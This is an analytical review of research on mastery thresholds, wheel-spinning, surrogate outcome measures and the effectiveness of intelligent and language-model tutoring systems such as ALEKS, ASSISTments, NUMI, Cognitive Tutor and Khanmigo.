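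Later counts from ASSISTments are lower. Wan and Beck found wheel-spinning in about 20 percent of 48,256 pairs from 2010–11. In *When practice does not make perfect*, Almeda (2018) applied the same definition to 287,093 cases from 2014–15, each one student's work on one problem set, and found wheel-spinning in 12 percent. Almeda suggests that Beck and Gong's figure was higher because they grouped the data by skill and included more types of problem set.

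The share also depends heavily on the mastery rule. Suppose again that a student is right half the time and learns nothing. If the rule requires three correct answers in a row, he has about a 49 percent chance of not meeting it within ten problems and so counting as a wheel-spinner. If it requires five in a row, the chance is 89 percent. A company could therefore report much less wheel-spinning just by making its rule easier, even if its students learned no more than before.

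Wan and Beck suspected that students get stuck because they lack prerequisite skills. A student who doesn't understand that 1/2 equals 3/6, for example, will have great difficulty with 1/2 + 1/3. Students who had done worst on a skill's prerequisites got stuck 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those who had done best. But when Wan and Beck replaced the prerequisites with two other skills chosen at random, their model was about as good at predicting who would get stuck. Much of the difference may therefore reflect general ability, diligence or help at home, so sending a stuck student back to an earlier topic might help less than the gap between 50 and 10 percent suggests.

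Almeda objects that the ten-problem definition treats a student who masters a skill on the 11th problem like one who still hasn't mastered it after 141. It also doesn't measure whether the skill lasts. Almeda therefore counted practice as productive only if the student eventually got three problems right in a row and then passed the first delayed retest. Of the 8,948 cases in which a student worked on ten or more problems, 2,093 (23 percent) met this standard. The true share is probably higher, because Almeda had to leave out students who reached mastery but never took a retest, but kept those who never reached it.

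### Guessing and clicking through hints

Some students look for a way to finish without learning the material, which Ryan Baker and colleagues call "gaming the system". A student might type 5, 6, 7 and so on until the tutor marks one correct, or click through the hints until the last one gives the answer. In 2004, Baker and colleagues found that students who frequently gamed the system scored lower on a later test than students who never did, even after allowing for students' prior knowledge.

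Software detects gaming from patterns in the log. Wan and Beck's model keeps running averages of how often a student guesses rapidly and how often he reaches the last hint on three problems in a row. This kind of running average gives the old value a weight of 0.7 and the newest problem a weight of 0.3. Three rapid guesses in a row raise it from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66, and one careful answer lowers it to 0.46.

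These signals are ambiguous. A quick answer may come from a student who knows the skill well, and a student who opens the last hint may be studying it as a worked example. So researchers also sit in classrooms and record what students do.

Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 students in the Philippines and found that gaming and wheel-spinning went together. Their causal analysis suggested that wheel-spinning leads to gaming, which could happen if students who can't do the problems give up and start to guess. Gaming could also easily produce wheel-spinning, because clicking through hints gets a student to the next problem but no closer to three correct answers in a row. The analysis also linked wheel-spinning to confusion but found no causal link to boredom. Because it infers causes from correlations, an unmeasured factor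 may still explain both behaviours. If wheel-spinning does lead to gaming, though, blocking the hint button would leave these students just as stuck.

### Why the easier rule appeared to work better

Matayoshi and colleagues found that, in the raw ALEKS data, students remember topics with the easier 3-point threshold better than those with the 5-point threshold. Both groups of topics start at around 80 percent correct, but after about two months the 3-point topics have fallen to just under 70 percent and the 5-point topics to about 55 percent. Someone who saw only these curves might conclude that less practice makes knowledge last longer.

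This is because ALEKS assigns the easier 3-point threshold to topics that the initial assessment left uncertain, with a middling estimated probability that the student already knew them. The 3-point group therefore includes topics that the student already knew or nearly knew, which she would remember better under either threshold.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a student in the 3-point group already knows 40 of 100 topics and learns the other 60 from scratch. Two months later, she gets 90 percent right on the topics she already knew and 55 percent on the rest, for an average of 69 percent. In the 5-point group, she learns all 100 topics from scratch, and the extra practice raises her score on them to 57 percent. The stricter rule improves her score on topics learned from scratch by 2 points, but it appears to be 12 points worse overall.

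*Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a 2022 study by Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun, used a regression discontinuity design to remove this effect. The design works because ALEKS switches from one threshold to the other at a fixed probability. If the cutoff were 30 percent, a topic estimated at 29 percent would need 5 points and one at 31 percent would need 3. Students are about equally likely to know either topic, so a sharp difference in what they remember later should come from the thresholds.

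The researchers kept only topics within 2 percentage points of the real cutoff. They also left out topics that ALEKS had classified on other grounds, such as a failed prerequisite. This left 580,317 later test questions from 436,735 students. Students had given an average of 3.6 correct answers while learning a topic under the stricter rule, compared with 2.3 under the easier one.

This comparison reversed the result. In the first week, students did about 3 percentage points better on topics they had learned under the stricter rule. The advantage shrank to less than 1 point after six weeks. Among students who had learned topics under both rules, the first-week advantage was also about 3 points.

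Matayoshi and colleagues also checked whether students had sought out the easier rule, since students could see which rule applied to a topic. If they had, topics just on the easier side of the cutoff should have been unusually common, but they weren't.

One selection effect could still explain part of the stricter rule's advantage. Students mastered 84.7 percent of the topics they started under the stricter rule and 86.5 percent under the easier one. The extra passes under the easier rule, about 2 percent of the total, probably came from students with a weaker grasp of the topic. Even if none of them could answer the later question, they would lower the easier rule's average by only about 1.4 points. That is less than half of the stricter rule's advantage in the first week, but it could account for all of the advantage that remained after six weeks.

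The study also applies only to topics near the cutoff. The extra practice might matter more for a topic that a student almost certainly doesn't know. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest requiring less practice near the cutoff, or spreading the extra problems over several sessions. ALEKS later assigned the two thresholds at random, and the results broadly agreed with the 2022 findings.

### The same patterns in recent data

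Newer ALEKS data, from April 2023 to November 2024, show a similar forgetting curve. In 1.4 million randomly drawn questions on mastered topics, Matayoshi and colleagues found that the share of correct answers started between 70 and 80 percent and levelled off at around 60 percent.

Even after mastering a topic, students who had early trouble with it tend to retain less. Students who got their first practice question right answered 67 to 68 percent of the later questions correctly, depending on the threshold, compared with 55 to 58 percent for those who got it wrong. Students who opened the worked explanation before trying to answer did slightly worse still, at 53 to 56 percent. They also needed about as many steps to master a topic as the students who started with an error, so they may have been struggling too, rather than preparing carefully.

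Selection can still distort such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that students who finished a lesson with a higher mastery estimate, such as 0.98 instead of 0.95, did better in the next lesson, but stronger students are also more likely to reach the higher estimate. Li raised the same problem in 2013 when considering whether ASSISTments should require four or five correct answers in a row instead of three. Students who manage five will do better later, but it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the extra practice and how much from screening out weaker students.

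## Randomized tests of mastery rules inside tutoring platforms

By randomly assigning how much practice its software requires, a tutoring company can separate the effect of extra practice from the effect of screening out weaker students. Researchers have tried this in ALEKS, ASSISTments and a Tennessee school district. A 2007 study of a geometry tutor had already examined whether students could practise less without forgetting more.

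### Less practice in a geometry tutor

Cen, Koedinger and Junker suspected that the Cognitive Tutor for geometry gave high school students more practice than they needed. According to LearnLab, many teachers wanted more, even for students who were making no mistakes. The researchers changed the tutor's settings in six units, mostly to cut practice on skills that earlier students had over-practised, and compared the new version with the original.

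Changing the prior can shorten or lengthen practice even if the mastery threshold stays the same. In the fractions example, raising the prior from 0.3 to 0.6 would let the student pass after two correct answers instead of three. In the unit on circles, the researchers lowered the prior, which increases the amount of practice required.

Students using the revised version finished about 22 minutes (12 percent) sooner. Most of the saving came from two units, parallelograms (5 minutes) and squares (14 minutes). The difference on parallelograms is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the difference on squares could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Both groups gained about 5 points between the pre-test and the post-test. Matayoshi and colleagues note that the group with less practice scored slightly lower on average on a retention test two weeks later, but the difference was not statistically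 significant (p = 0.60).

LearnLab takes this as evidence that the extra practice was unnecessary. But a small experiment can easily miss a real loss, and LearnLab does not report how many students took part or how the researchers divided them. The p-value of 0.60 still allows a rough calculation, because it means that the difference was about half its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If each group had 50 students, the standard error would be 0.2 SD and the observed loss about 0.1 SD. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a loss of 0.5 SD to a gain of 0.3 SD. Few teachers would accept a loss of 0.5 SD to save 22 minutes. With 1,000 students in each group and the same p-value, the interval would run from a loss of 0.11 SD to a gain of 0.06 SD, and the researchers could rule out serious harm.

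The time saved could still be valuable. By 2006, more than 475,000 students had used Cognitive Tutors, and LearnLab calculates that saving each of them four hours a year would free nearly two million hours.

### Two thresholds in ALEKS

ALEKS has enough students to detect much smaller differences. In April 2023 the company began to assign its two mastery thresholds at random in a small share of cases. Each time a student started a topic, the topic had a 5 percent chance of requiring 3 points and a 5 percent chance of requiring 5. Otherwise, the usual rule applied. By November 2024, students had started almost 33 million topics with randomly assigned thresholds.

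| | 3-point threshold | 5-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Topics mastered, of those started | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Average time on a topic | 5.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Answers and explanations viewed before mastery | 5.4 | 7.4 |

Students took two extra actions under the stricter rule, mostly correct answers. To measure the benefit, Matayoshi and colleagues analyzed the 1.4 million randomly drawn questions used to build their newer forgetting curve. In the first week after mastery, students scored just under 3 percentage points higher on topics they had learned under the stricter rule. After six weeks, the advantage was between 1 and 2 points.

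These results are close to those of the company's 2022 study of topics near the cutoff, though the advantage faded less. They also fit a 1992 review of overlearning by Driskell, Willis and Copper, which Matayoshi and colleagues cite. It estimated that the benefit of extra practice on cognitive tasks disappears after about 38 days.

Struggling students gained more at first. The stricter rule's advantage started at more than 4 points and then declined among students who began a topic with a wrong answer or by opening the explanation, while it stayed between 1 and 2 points among those who got the first question right. Gains were also larger on topics that students tend to forget. One of the largest estimated gains was for writing an inequality to match a graph on a number line, and one of the smallest was for adding integers. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest that more complex material benefits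 more from practice, but they call this speculative, and a topic that most students already remember has less room to improve.

As in the 2022 study, screening may explain part of the stricter rule's advantage, because students mastered slightly fewer of the topics they started under that rule. Suppose that six weeks later they can still do 60 percent of the topics they mastered under the easier rule and 61.5 percent of those they mastered under the stricter one. Under either rule, they can then still do 48.5 of every 100 topics they started. This calculation slightly underestimates retention under the stricter rule, since a student who reached 3 points but not 5 may still remember something.

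The extra time matters more. The stricter rule adds 1.5 minutes a topic, or 150 minutes over 100 topics. A student under the easier rule could use that time to start another 29 topics and, at the same rates, could still do about 14 of them six weeks later. She could also use it to review old topics. Matayoshi and colleagues reach a similar view and suggest that ALEKS use the stricter threshold less often, for instance by letting a student pass if she starts a topic with two correct answers.

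All four researchers work for McGraw Hill ALEKS, which sells the program and may benefit if students complete more topics. Random assignment and randomly drawn test questions leave less room for bias than in most company studies, but the test is still the company's own. The test also misses students who stop using ALEKS before their next assessment. And because ALEKS drew a threshold separately for each topic, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a student worked under the easier rule all year and reached every new topic with slightly weaker prerequisites.

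ASSISTments has run similar experiments with streaks. In *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments*, Prihar, Syed and colleagues pooled tests that randomly assigned students to need two, three, four or five correct answers in a row. Each comparison had about 850 to 2,000 students. Stricter rules led more students to quit before finishing. Among those who finished, they found no significant difference in learning, even though students who persist until they get five in a row are probably stronger to begin with.

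The two-in-a-row rule had the best results when the researchers included every student, because they gave a score of zero to students who didn't finish. Some of those students may have learned a good deal before they stopped. The experiments also measured learning only during the assignment or right after it, so they can't show whether the longer streaks helped a month later.

### A mastery rule with and without AI help

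If extra practice under a mastery rule does little for retention, the reason may be what students do after a mistake. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built NUMI, a mathematics platform, to test this idea. In March 2026, students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used it for one class period of about 50 minutes. Of the 6,997 who logged in, 6,327 took a test about a week later.

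NUMI randomized each student in three ways. It assigned one of two topics, such as dividing fractions or working with percentages for sixth-graders. It either required three correct answers in a row before students could move on or let them move on after trying at least one question. It also randomly gave some students a language-model tutor. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after a mistake. Students with the tutor could ask for help with the first step, and after a mistake the tutor guided them through the solution. The tutor never stated the final answer.

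Each topic had two exercises, the second usually harder. The later test had one question for each exercise in both topics, so every student answered two questions on material she had practised in NUMI and two on material she had not. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the difference between strong and weak students. For students without the AI tutor, the first exercise went as follows:

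| First exercise, no AI tutor | Free to move on | Three in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 15.7 minutes |
| Students who got three in a row | 29.6% | 58.3% |
| Advantage of practised over unpractised question, a week later | 4.3 points | 3.1 points |

The rule almost doubled the share of students who got three questions right in a row, an increase of 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no detectable gain on the test. Students under the rule completed 4.6 more questions but got only 1.2 more right. Their success rate on the extra questions was 27 percent, compared with 43 percent for the students who were free to move on.

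The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from the rule. Across both exercises, practice raised scores by about 5.4 points a question among students with neither the rule nor the AI tutor. The estimated effect of adding the rule was a loss of half a point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 2.8. So the rule might have increased the benefit of practice by about half, but it almost certainly did not double it.

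The rule also took time away from the second exercise. Only 56 percent of students under the rule began it, compared with 78 percent of the others. The last row of the table shows no gain on the first exercise alone, even though students under the rule spent almost seven more minutes on it, so losses on the second exercise were not hiding a gain on the first.

AI help made students slower and more accurate. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it. After a mistake, their next answer was right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent without AI, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach another correct answer.

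A week later, students with the rule and the AI tutor got 40.2 percent right on the practised question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent for those with the rule alone. The two groups scored almost the same on the matching unpractised question, which suggests that the AI tutor improved learning of the practised material rather than just making students try harder on the test. But the 3-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). When the researchers combined both exercises and subtracted the unpractised scores, the advantage fell to 1.3 points a question, less than its standard error.

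Oreopoulos and colleagues sensibly focused on the first exercise because almost everyone reached it. But a single question per exercise is a crude measure, and the test used the same types of problem as the practice. The platform also ran slowly on some days, which probably held back the AI tutor more because it requires more exchanges with the student. A few weeks of regular use might produce a larger gain, or students might tire of the walkthroughs and skip them. With either version, about six in ten students still got the practised question wrong a week later.

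### What platform experiments usually record

ALEKS and NUMI both tested students after a delay, but most experiments inside learning platforms use more immediate measures. Of the 50 ASSISTments experiments that Prihar and colleagues pooled, 44 percent recorded how many problems a student needed to reach mastery, and another 44 percent recorded a post-test score. The rest used the gain from pre-test to post-test, the share of correct answers during the assignment, or completion. The post-tests came at the end of the assignment, so none of these outcomes measured whether knowledge lasted.

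The number of problems students need to reach mastery is a particularly risky outcome measure when an experiment changes the mastery rule, because an easier rule automatically lowers both that number and the count of wheel-spinning students.

Some experiments measure only how a student does on the next problem. ASSISTments has done this with a system called TeacherASSIST, which chooses at random among more than 7,000 hints and explanations written by 11 educators. Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues explain in *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures* that a student may see a different random hint on every problem, so it is hard to tell by the end of the assignment which hint made the difference. On the next problem, most of the other hints have not yet had a chance to affect the student's performance.

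Other platforms measure how much people use them. In its tests of half-life regression, Duolingo recorded whether students came back the next day. *Beyond A/B Testing* (2018) describes experiments in online university courses on emails and introductory activities meant to increase engagement and prevent dropout. More use may well lead to more learning, but an early rise in activity may not even mean that more students will finish a course. EdSurge's *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (2020) reports on an experiment that asked students in 250 edX courses to plan their work in advance. Activity rose for a week or two before the effect faded, and planning had no significant effect on how many people completed the course.

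Technology companies also face this problem. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a discussion among them in which long-term effects were listed as a top concern, because most experiments in the industry run for two weeks or less.

Many experiments are also too small to measure their outcomes precisely. Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests*, analyzed more than 250 randomized comparisons from ASSISTments. They used records of earlier students to predict each participant's result, then removed the predictable part from the actual results. On average, this improved precision as much as adding 20 percent more students. A company can use this method to estimate effects on next-problem scores or post-tests more precisely, but the estimates still cover only those scores.

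### When a quick result can stand in for a later one

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers look at whether tumours shrink, an early outcome they call a surrogate. A surrogate can mislead even if it correlates with survival, because a drug could shrink tumours but shorten lives through its side effects.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion: once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help you predict the final outcome. For a tutor, suppose students who get three answers right in a row have a 60 percent chance of solving a similar problem next month, and other students have a 30 percent chance. If these chances are the same in the old and new versions of the tutor, the new version can improve next month's results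 only by helping more students get three in a row, and streaks are a valid surrogate. If the new version prints a clue above each answer box, more students will get three in a row, but those who do may have only a 45 percent chance of solving the problem next month. In both versions, students with streaks would still do better next month than students without them, but the company could no longer use streaks to compare the versions.

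Researchers often break the criterion into four checks. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists them:

- the treatment improves the final outcome
- the treatment improves the surrogate
- the surrogate and the final outcome are correlated
- the treatment's effect on the final outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate

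The last check is weaker than it looks, because a trial with too few participants can miss a remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Athey and colleagues combine several early outcomes into one forecast, which they call a surrogate index. One of their examples is a policy that reduces class sizes, where the goal is for more students to finish high school and the early outcomes are scores in mathematics and reading. An experiment shows how much smaller classes raise each score. A separate set of records, from students who were not in the experiment, shows how graduation varies with the two scores. In the simplest case, the predicted effect is

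effect on graduation = (effect on mathematics × a) + (effect on reading × b)

where a and b come from the separate records. With invented numbers, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each point goes with an increase in graduation of 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 0.3 for reading. The index predicts that graduation will rise by 2.6 points.

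This prediction is right only under three conditions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once the researchers adjust for what they know about the students. The scores together must satisfy Prentice's criterion, so that smaller classes affect graduation only through the scores. And the relationship between scores and graduation must be the same in the experiment as in the other records. The second condition is the hardest to defend, because smaller classes may also improve students' behaviour or persistence, which tests don't fully capture. If the experiment never measures graduation, researchers can't detect the resulting error from its data.

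Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which they already had nine years of results. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early outcomes there and data from three other sites. With outcomes from the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the true effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller. But employment in the second year is closely related to employment in the ninth, probably more closely than a quiz score is to understanding a year later. Athey and colleagues don't assume that one success carries over to other settings, so they propose that researchers build a library of indices, each checked against long-term results from several similar experiments.

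Education has little of this yet, but Prihar and colleagues made a start with 51 comparisons from 31 ASSISTments experiments. For each comparison, they calculated the treatment's effect on the post-test and on several measures from the next problem. Effects on the post-test had a correlation of 0.62 with effects on next-problem correctness, −0.59 with effects on how often students asked for help, and only 0.04 with effects on response time. Neural networks trained on students' click sequences predicted post-test effects no better than next-problem correctness did.

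The post-test came at the end of the same assignment, though, so the study validated a measure taken after one problem against one taken a few problems later. Prihar and colleagues acknowledge that such a post-test probably reflects performance more than learning. They add that requiring three correct answers in a row before the post-test brings all students to a similar level, which may remove much of the treatment's effect.

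A correlation of 0.62 is also weak evidence about effects at a longer delay. Suppose effects on the post-test also had a correlation of 0.62 with effects a month later. The correlation between next-problem effects and effects a month later could then be anything from −0.23 to 1. Chance may also have inflated the original correlation. If one group happens to get stronger students, it will tend to do better on both the next problem and the post-test, even if the treatment does nothing.

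Prentice's criterion concerns students within one experiment, while Prihar and colleagues compared effects across many experiments. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper about testing language-model products, shows that a surrogate can pass either test and fail the other. A company choosing among many versions of its tutor mainly needs quick effects to predict later ones across versions. To learn whether they do, it has to run at least some experiments that measure both.

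### Three in a row as a surrogate in NUMI

NUMI recorded the assigned rule, the streaks and the later test for the same students, so its data can show whether getting three correct answers in a row is a valid surrogate for remembering the material a week later.

NUMI fails the first of the four checks because the mastery rule had no detectable effect on the later test. That also leaves no effect to explain in the fourth check. NUMI passes the other two. The rule clearly raised the number of streaks, and students who achieved a streak did better later. Among students under the rule without the AI tutor, 44.9 percent of those who got three in a row on the first exercise answered the practised question correctly a week later, compared with 25.7 percent of those who didn't.

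A simple surrogate index assumes that getting three in a row is always worth 19.2 points on the later question. On that assumption, giving a streak to another 28.7 percent of students should have raised the average score by about 5.5 points (0.287 × 19.2). The estimate for the first exercise, after subtracting the unpractised question, was a loss of 1.2 points. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 3.3, which excludes the predicted gain. The comparison is rough because the 19.2-point gap comes from students under the rule and might be different among those who were free to move on.

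The prediction could fail because a streak means something different under each rule. A student who is free to leave may get two questions right and move on without a streak, yet understand the material as well as someone who had to stay for a third question. Requiring a third question gives such students a streak without teaching them much.

Luck may matter as well. Students completed about five questions in the first exercise when they were free to move on and about ten under the rule. A student who is right half the time and learns nothing has a 25 percent chance of getting three right in a row within five questions and a 51 percent chance within ten. That increase is almost as large as the one in NUMI. Real students vary, and some surely learned from the extra questions, but the rule could have produced most of the additional streaks just by giving students more tries.

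The AI tutor had the opposite pattern. Among students under the mastery rule, the share who got three in a row was about 1.5 points lower with the tutor than without it, a difference well within chance, but scores on the practised question a week later were about 3 points higher. If NUMI's designers had judged both features by same-day streaks, they would have kept the mastery rule and dropped the AI tutor.

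## Results on examinations the tutor did not set

The designers of ALEKS and NUMI tested students after a delay, but with questions they had written themselves. Tutored students have usually gained much less on outside examinations than on tests that researchers wrote for their own studies.

### Fifty evaluations and two kinds of test

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, combined 50 controlled evaluations from almost three decades, chosen from about 550 candidate reports. Students who used a tutoring system did better than conventionally taught students in 46 of the 50. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

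Most of these evaluations used a local test, meaning one that somebody wrote for that course or study. A few used a standardized test, such as a commercial test or a state examination, and the gains there were far smaller:

| Test | Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 SD |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 SD |
| Standardized | 9 | 0.13 SD |

Of the 15 features Kulik and Fletcher recorded for each evaluation, the type of test was most strongly related to the size of the effect. They had excluded evaluations whose tests reused problems from the lessons, so students weren't just seeing the same questions again.

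The 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutors show the same split, with an average gain of 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardized ones. Reviewers had disagreed about this software because the early reviews, which reported large gains, relied entirely on local tests, while the later reviews that found little or no gain relied on standardized ones.

In 2013, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, estimated an average effect of only 0.01 to 0.09 SD for school mathematics. Kulik and Fletcher's estimate was 0.40 SD. They object that the earlier review included simpler software and some badly matched comparison groups. But their own average was 0.10 SD in the eight school mathematics studies that used only standardized tests, so the two reviews differ little on those tests.

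### Why the two kinds of test disagree

One explanation is that tutors prepare students for little beyond the tutor's own kind of problem. Kulik and Fletcher prefer the explanation that standardized multiple-choice tests mostly measure whether students recognise the right answer, rather than the problem solving that Cognitive Tutors teach. The results may also have little to do with the type of test, because researchers mostly used standardized tests in large studies, where many teachers were new to the software and probably used it less well.

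Three studies of early Cognitive Tutors help here, because they gave the same students both kinds of test:

| Students | Local test | Standardized test |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-graders, 1993–94 | 0.99 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Seventh-graders, 2000–01 | 0.71 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Eighth-graders, 2001–02 | 0.28 SD | 0.13 SD |

Within each row, the teachers, classes and hours of tutoring are the same, so poor implementation can't explain the difference, which averages 0.44 SD. The other 12 Cognitive Tutor studies used only one kind of test each, and the gap between the averages for the two kinds is 0.75 SD (0.82 against 0.07). By this rough comparison, a little over half of that gap comes from the tests themselves and the rest from other differences between the studies. However, only three studies used both kinds of test, and the one with seventh-graders had just ten tutored students.

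Implementation also matters. Kulik and Fletcher found four evaluations in which part of the trial had gone badly and part had gone well. The median effect was 0.44 SD in the parts that went well and about zero in the others. In one evaluation, a teacher who knew a geometry tutor well walked around the room helping students while they used it, and his classes gained 0.96 SD. Two teachers who were new to the software graded papers while their students worked, and those students scored 0.23 SD below conventional classes. In another evaluation, the tutor took up to a minute to respond on the first day and had no effect. The next session had no such delays and produced a gain of 0.31 SD.

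Gains seem to be smaller on standardized tests more because of what the tests cover than because of their multiple-choice format. In the 17 evaluations that used only multiple-choice or similar questions, the average effect was 0.53 SD, four times the average for standardized tests, so some of those evaluations must have used local tests and found large gains.

These scores can't settle the disagreement over whether the tutor teaches too narrowly or the standardized test measures too narrowly, because the local test matches the lessons better either way. To decide which test is closer to what students need, researchers would have to look at other evidence, such as how the students do in their next course or at work.

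The US Navy came close to doing this with the Digital Tutor, which trains information technology technicians. In one evaluation, 12 sailors spent 16 weeks with the tutor and another 12 spent 35 weeks in a conventional course. An outside party wrote the tests, which included an oral examination before a review board and troubleshooting in teams of three, using real requests for technical help. The tutored sailors scored 3.18 SD higher, the largest effect in Kulik and Fletcher's collection. That figure is very uncertain with only 24 people, but the evaluation shows that a test can be independent of the tutor's designers and still match what the tutor teaches. Kulik and Fletcher count these tests as local.

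### The dispute over mastery learning

Researchers had earlier disagreed in much the same way about mastery learning in ordinary classrooms. In 1987 Robert Slavin reviewed studies in which whole classes had used it for at least four weeks. He found essentially no benefit on standardized tests, moderate benefits on tests the experimenters had made, and little evidence that those benefits lasted. In 1990 Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns published a more favourable review. James Kulik and Fletcher later reported its average gains as 0.57 SD on local tests and 0.29 SD on standardized ones. Both sides found larger gains on local tests but disagreed about whether there were any on standardized tests.

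Slavin suggested how the local gains could be real even if standardized tests don't show them. A class that waits for everybody to master each unit has less time for later units. Suppose a conventional class covers ten units in a year and its students can do 60 percent of the problems in each. A mastery class covers only eight units, but its students can do 75 percent of the problems. On a local test of those eight units, the mastery class scores 75 percent and the conventional class 60. On a standardized test of all ten, the mastery class scores 75 percent on eight units and nothing on the other two, which averages 60 percent, the same as the conventional class.

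An adaptive tutor can hold back one student without holding back the whole class. In the NUMI trial, students who had to give three correct answers in a row were much less likely to reach the second exercise. Over a year, a student who spends longer on each topic may not reach the last chapters before an examination that covers them.

### New tests and late tests

A test written by people unconnected with the tutor may still come soon after students stop practising, as a state examination would if it were held the day after a lesson. Conversely, ALEKS gives students randomly drawn questions weeks after mastery, but those questions are the tutor's own.

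An end-of-year examination may not test students after a long delay or on unfamiliar problems. If students use the tutor until the week of the examination, they will have learned some of the material eight months earlier and some only a few days earlier, and a good teacher will have reviewed the older material in class. If the tutor's designers modelled their problems on past papers, the examination won't be entirely new to the students either.

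This makes it hard to interpret the results on timing in Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*. They combined 18 randomized experiments in US schools, published between 2011 and 2021, and found an average effect of 0.27 SD:

| Results included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Researcher-made tests | 0.48 SD |
| Standardized tests | 0.20 SD |
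| Tests immediately after the tutoring | 0.46 SD |
| Tests at the end of the school year | 0.16 SD |
| Programmes longer than six months | 0.11 SD |

The averages don't show how much of the drop from 0.46 to 0.16 SD is due to forgetting. Tests at the end of the year are also more likely to be standardised and to follow longer programmes, in which teachers and students may have lost interest. Half of the results come from one reading programme, the Intelligent Tutoring System for the Structure Strategy, which teaches students to use the way a text is organised. Its effects were 0.75 SD immediately and 0.34 SD at the end of the year. Comparing these two figures avoids differences between programmes, but they may come from different tests.

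The gap between researcher-made and standardized tests is uncertain here too, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the researcher-made tests runs from −0.15 to 1.12 SD. Leite and colleagues also cite a 2014 review by Ma and colleagues that found almost no gap, with 0.41 SD on one kind of test and 0.42 SD on the other, although it included studies with much weaker designs. Still, Leite and colleagues' own average of 0.20 SD on standardized tests is fairly precise, and a little higher than Kulik and Fletcher's 0.13.

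### Cognitive Tutor Algebra over two years

The largest evaluation in Kulik and Fletcher's collection is a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They paired similar schools in seven states and randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt the course. Students took an algebra test from an outside publisher at the end of the year. Nearly 10,000 students took part in the first year and about as many new ones in the second.

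According to the Institute of Education Sciences, first-year scores did not differ significantly between the two groups of schools. Kulik and Fletcher put the effect at −0.06 SD. In the second year, high school students who took the course scored about 0.2 SD higher. The estimate for middle schools was similar, but fewer students took part, so it could be due to chance.

The second year's students were also new to the course, so the improvement most likely came from their teachers having taught it once before. This fits the geometry classes in which only the experienced teacher's students gained. A district that tried the course for one year would probably have dropped it because of the scores.

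Kulik and Fletcher count only the second year, because they exclude trials with weak implementation. That suits a researcher who wants to know what a tutor can do when teachers use it well, but a school has to go through the first year too. Averaging the two years would lower their overall mean for standardized tests by only about 0.01 SD.

The test was new to the students, but it was not given after a delay, and the course included a textbook and teacher-led lessons as well as the software. There is little sign that the benefit extended beyond algebra. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a review of several trials, rates the algebra course as having mixed effects on algebra and no discernible effects on general mathematics. It rates the geometry course as potentially harmful. In a trial in eight Baltimore County high schools, students who took the geometry course scored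 0.19 SD lower than those who did not.

### Khan Academy with an AI tutor

Khanmigo, a language-model tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, appears in a chat window beside the exercises and asks guiding questions without giving the answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test of Khanmigo over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who were behind in mathematics already attended remedial sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included some other mathematics software.

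The outcome was the MAP test, which students take three times a year:

| | Gain over the school year | Hours of practice |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD | 5.7 |
| Second year | 0.08 SD | 10.8 |
| Both years combined | 0.06 SD | |

Only the second year's gain is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance, so the larger second-year gain is weak evidence that more practice or better implementation helped.

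These averages include students who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. In the second year, adjusting for them gives an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this is the number he wants "to anchor on". The adjustment assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave the sessions. If they keep some of what they gained, 0.14 SD is too high.

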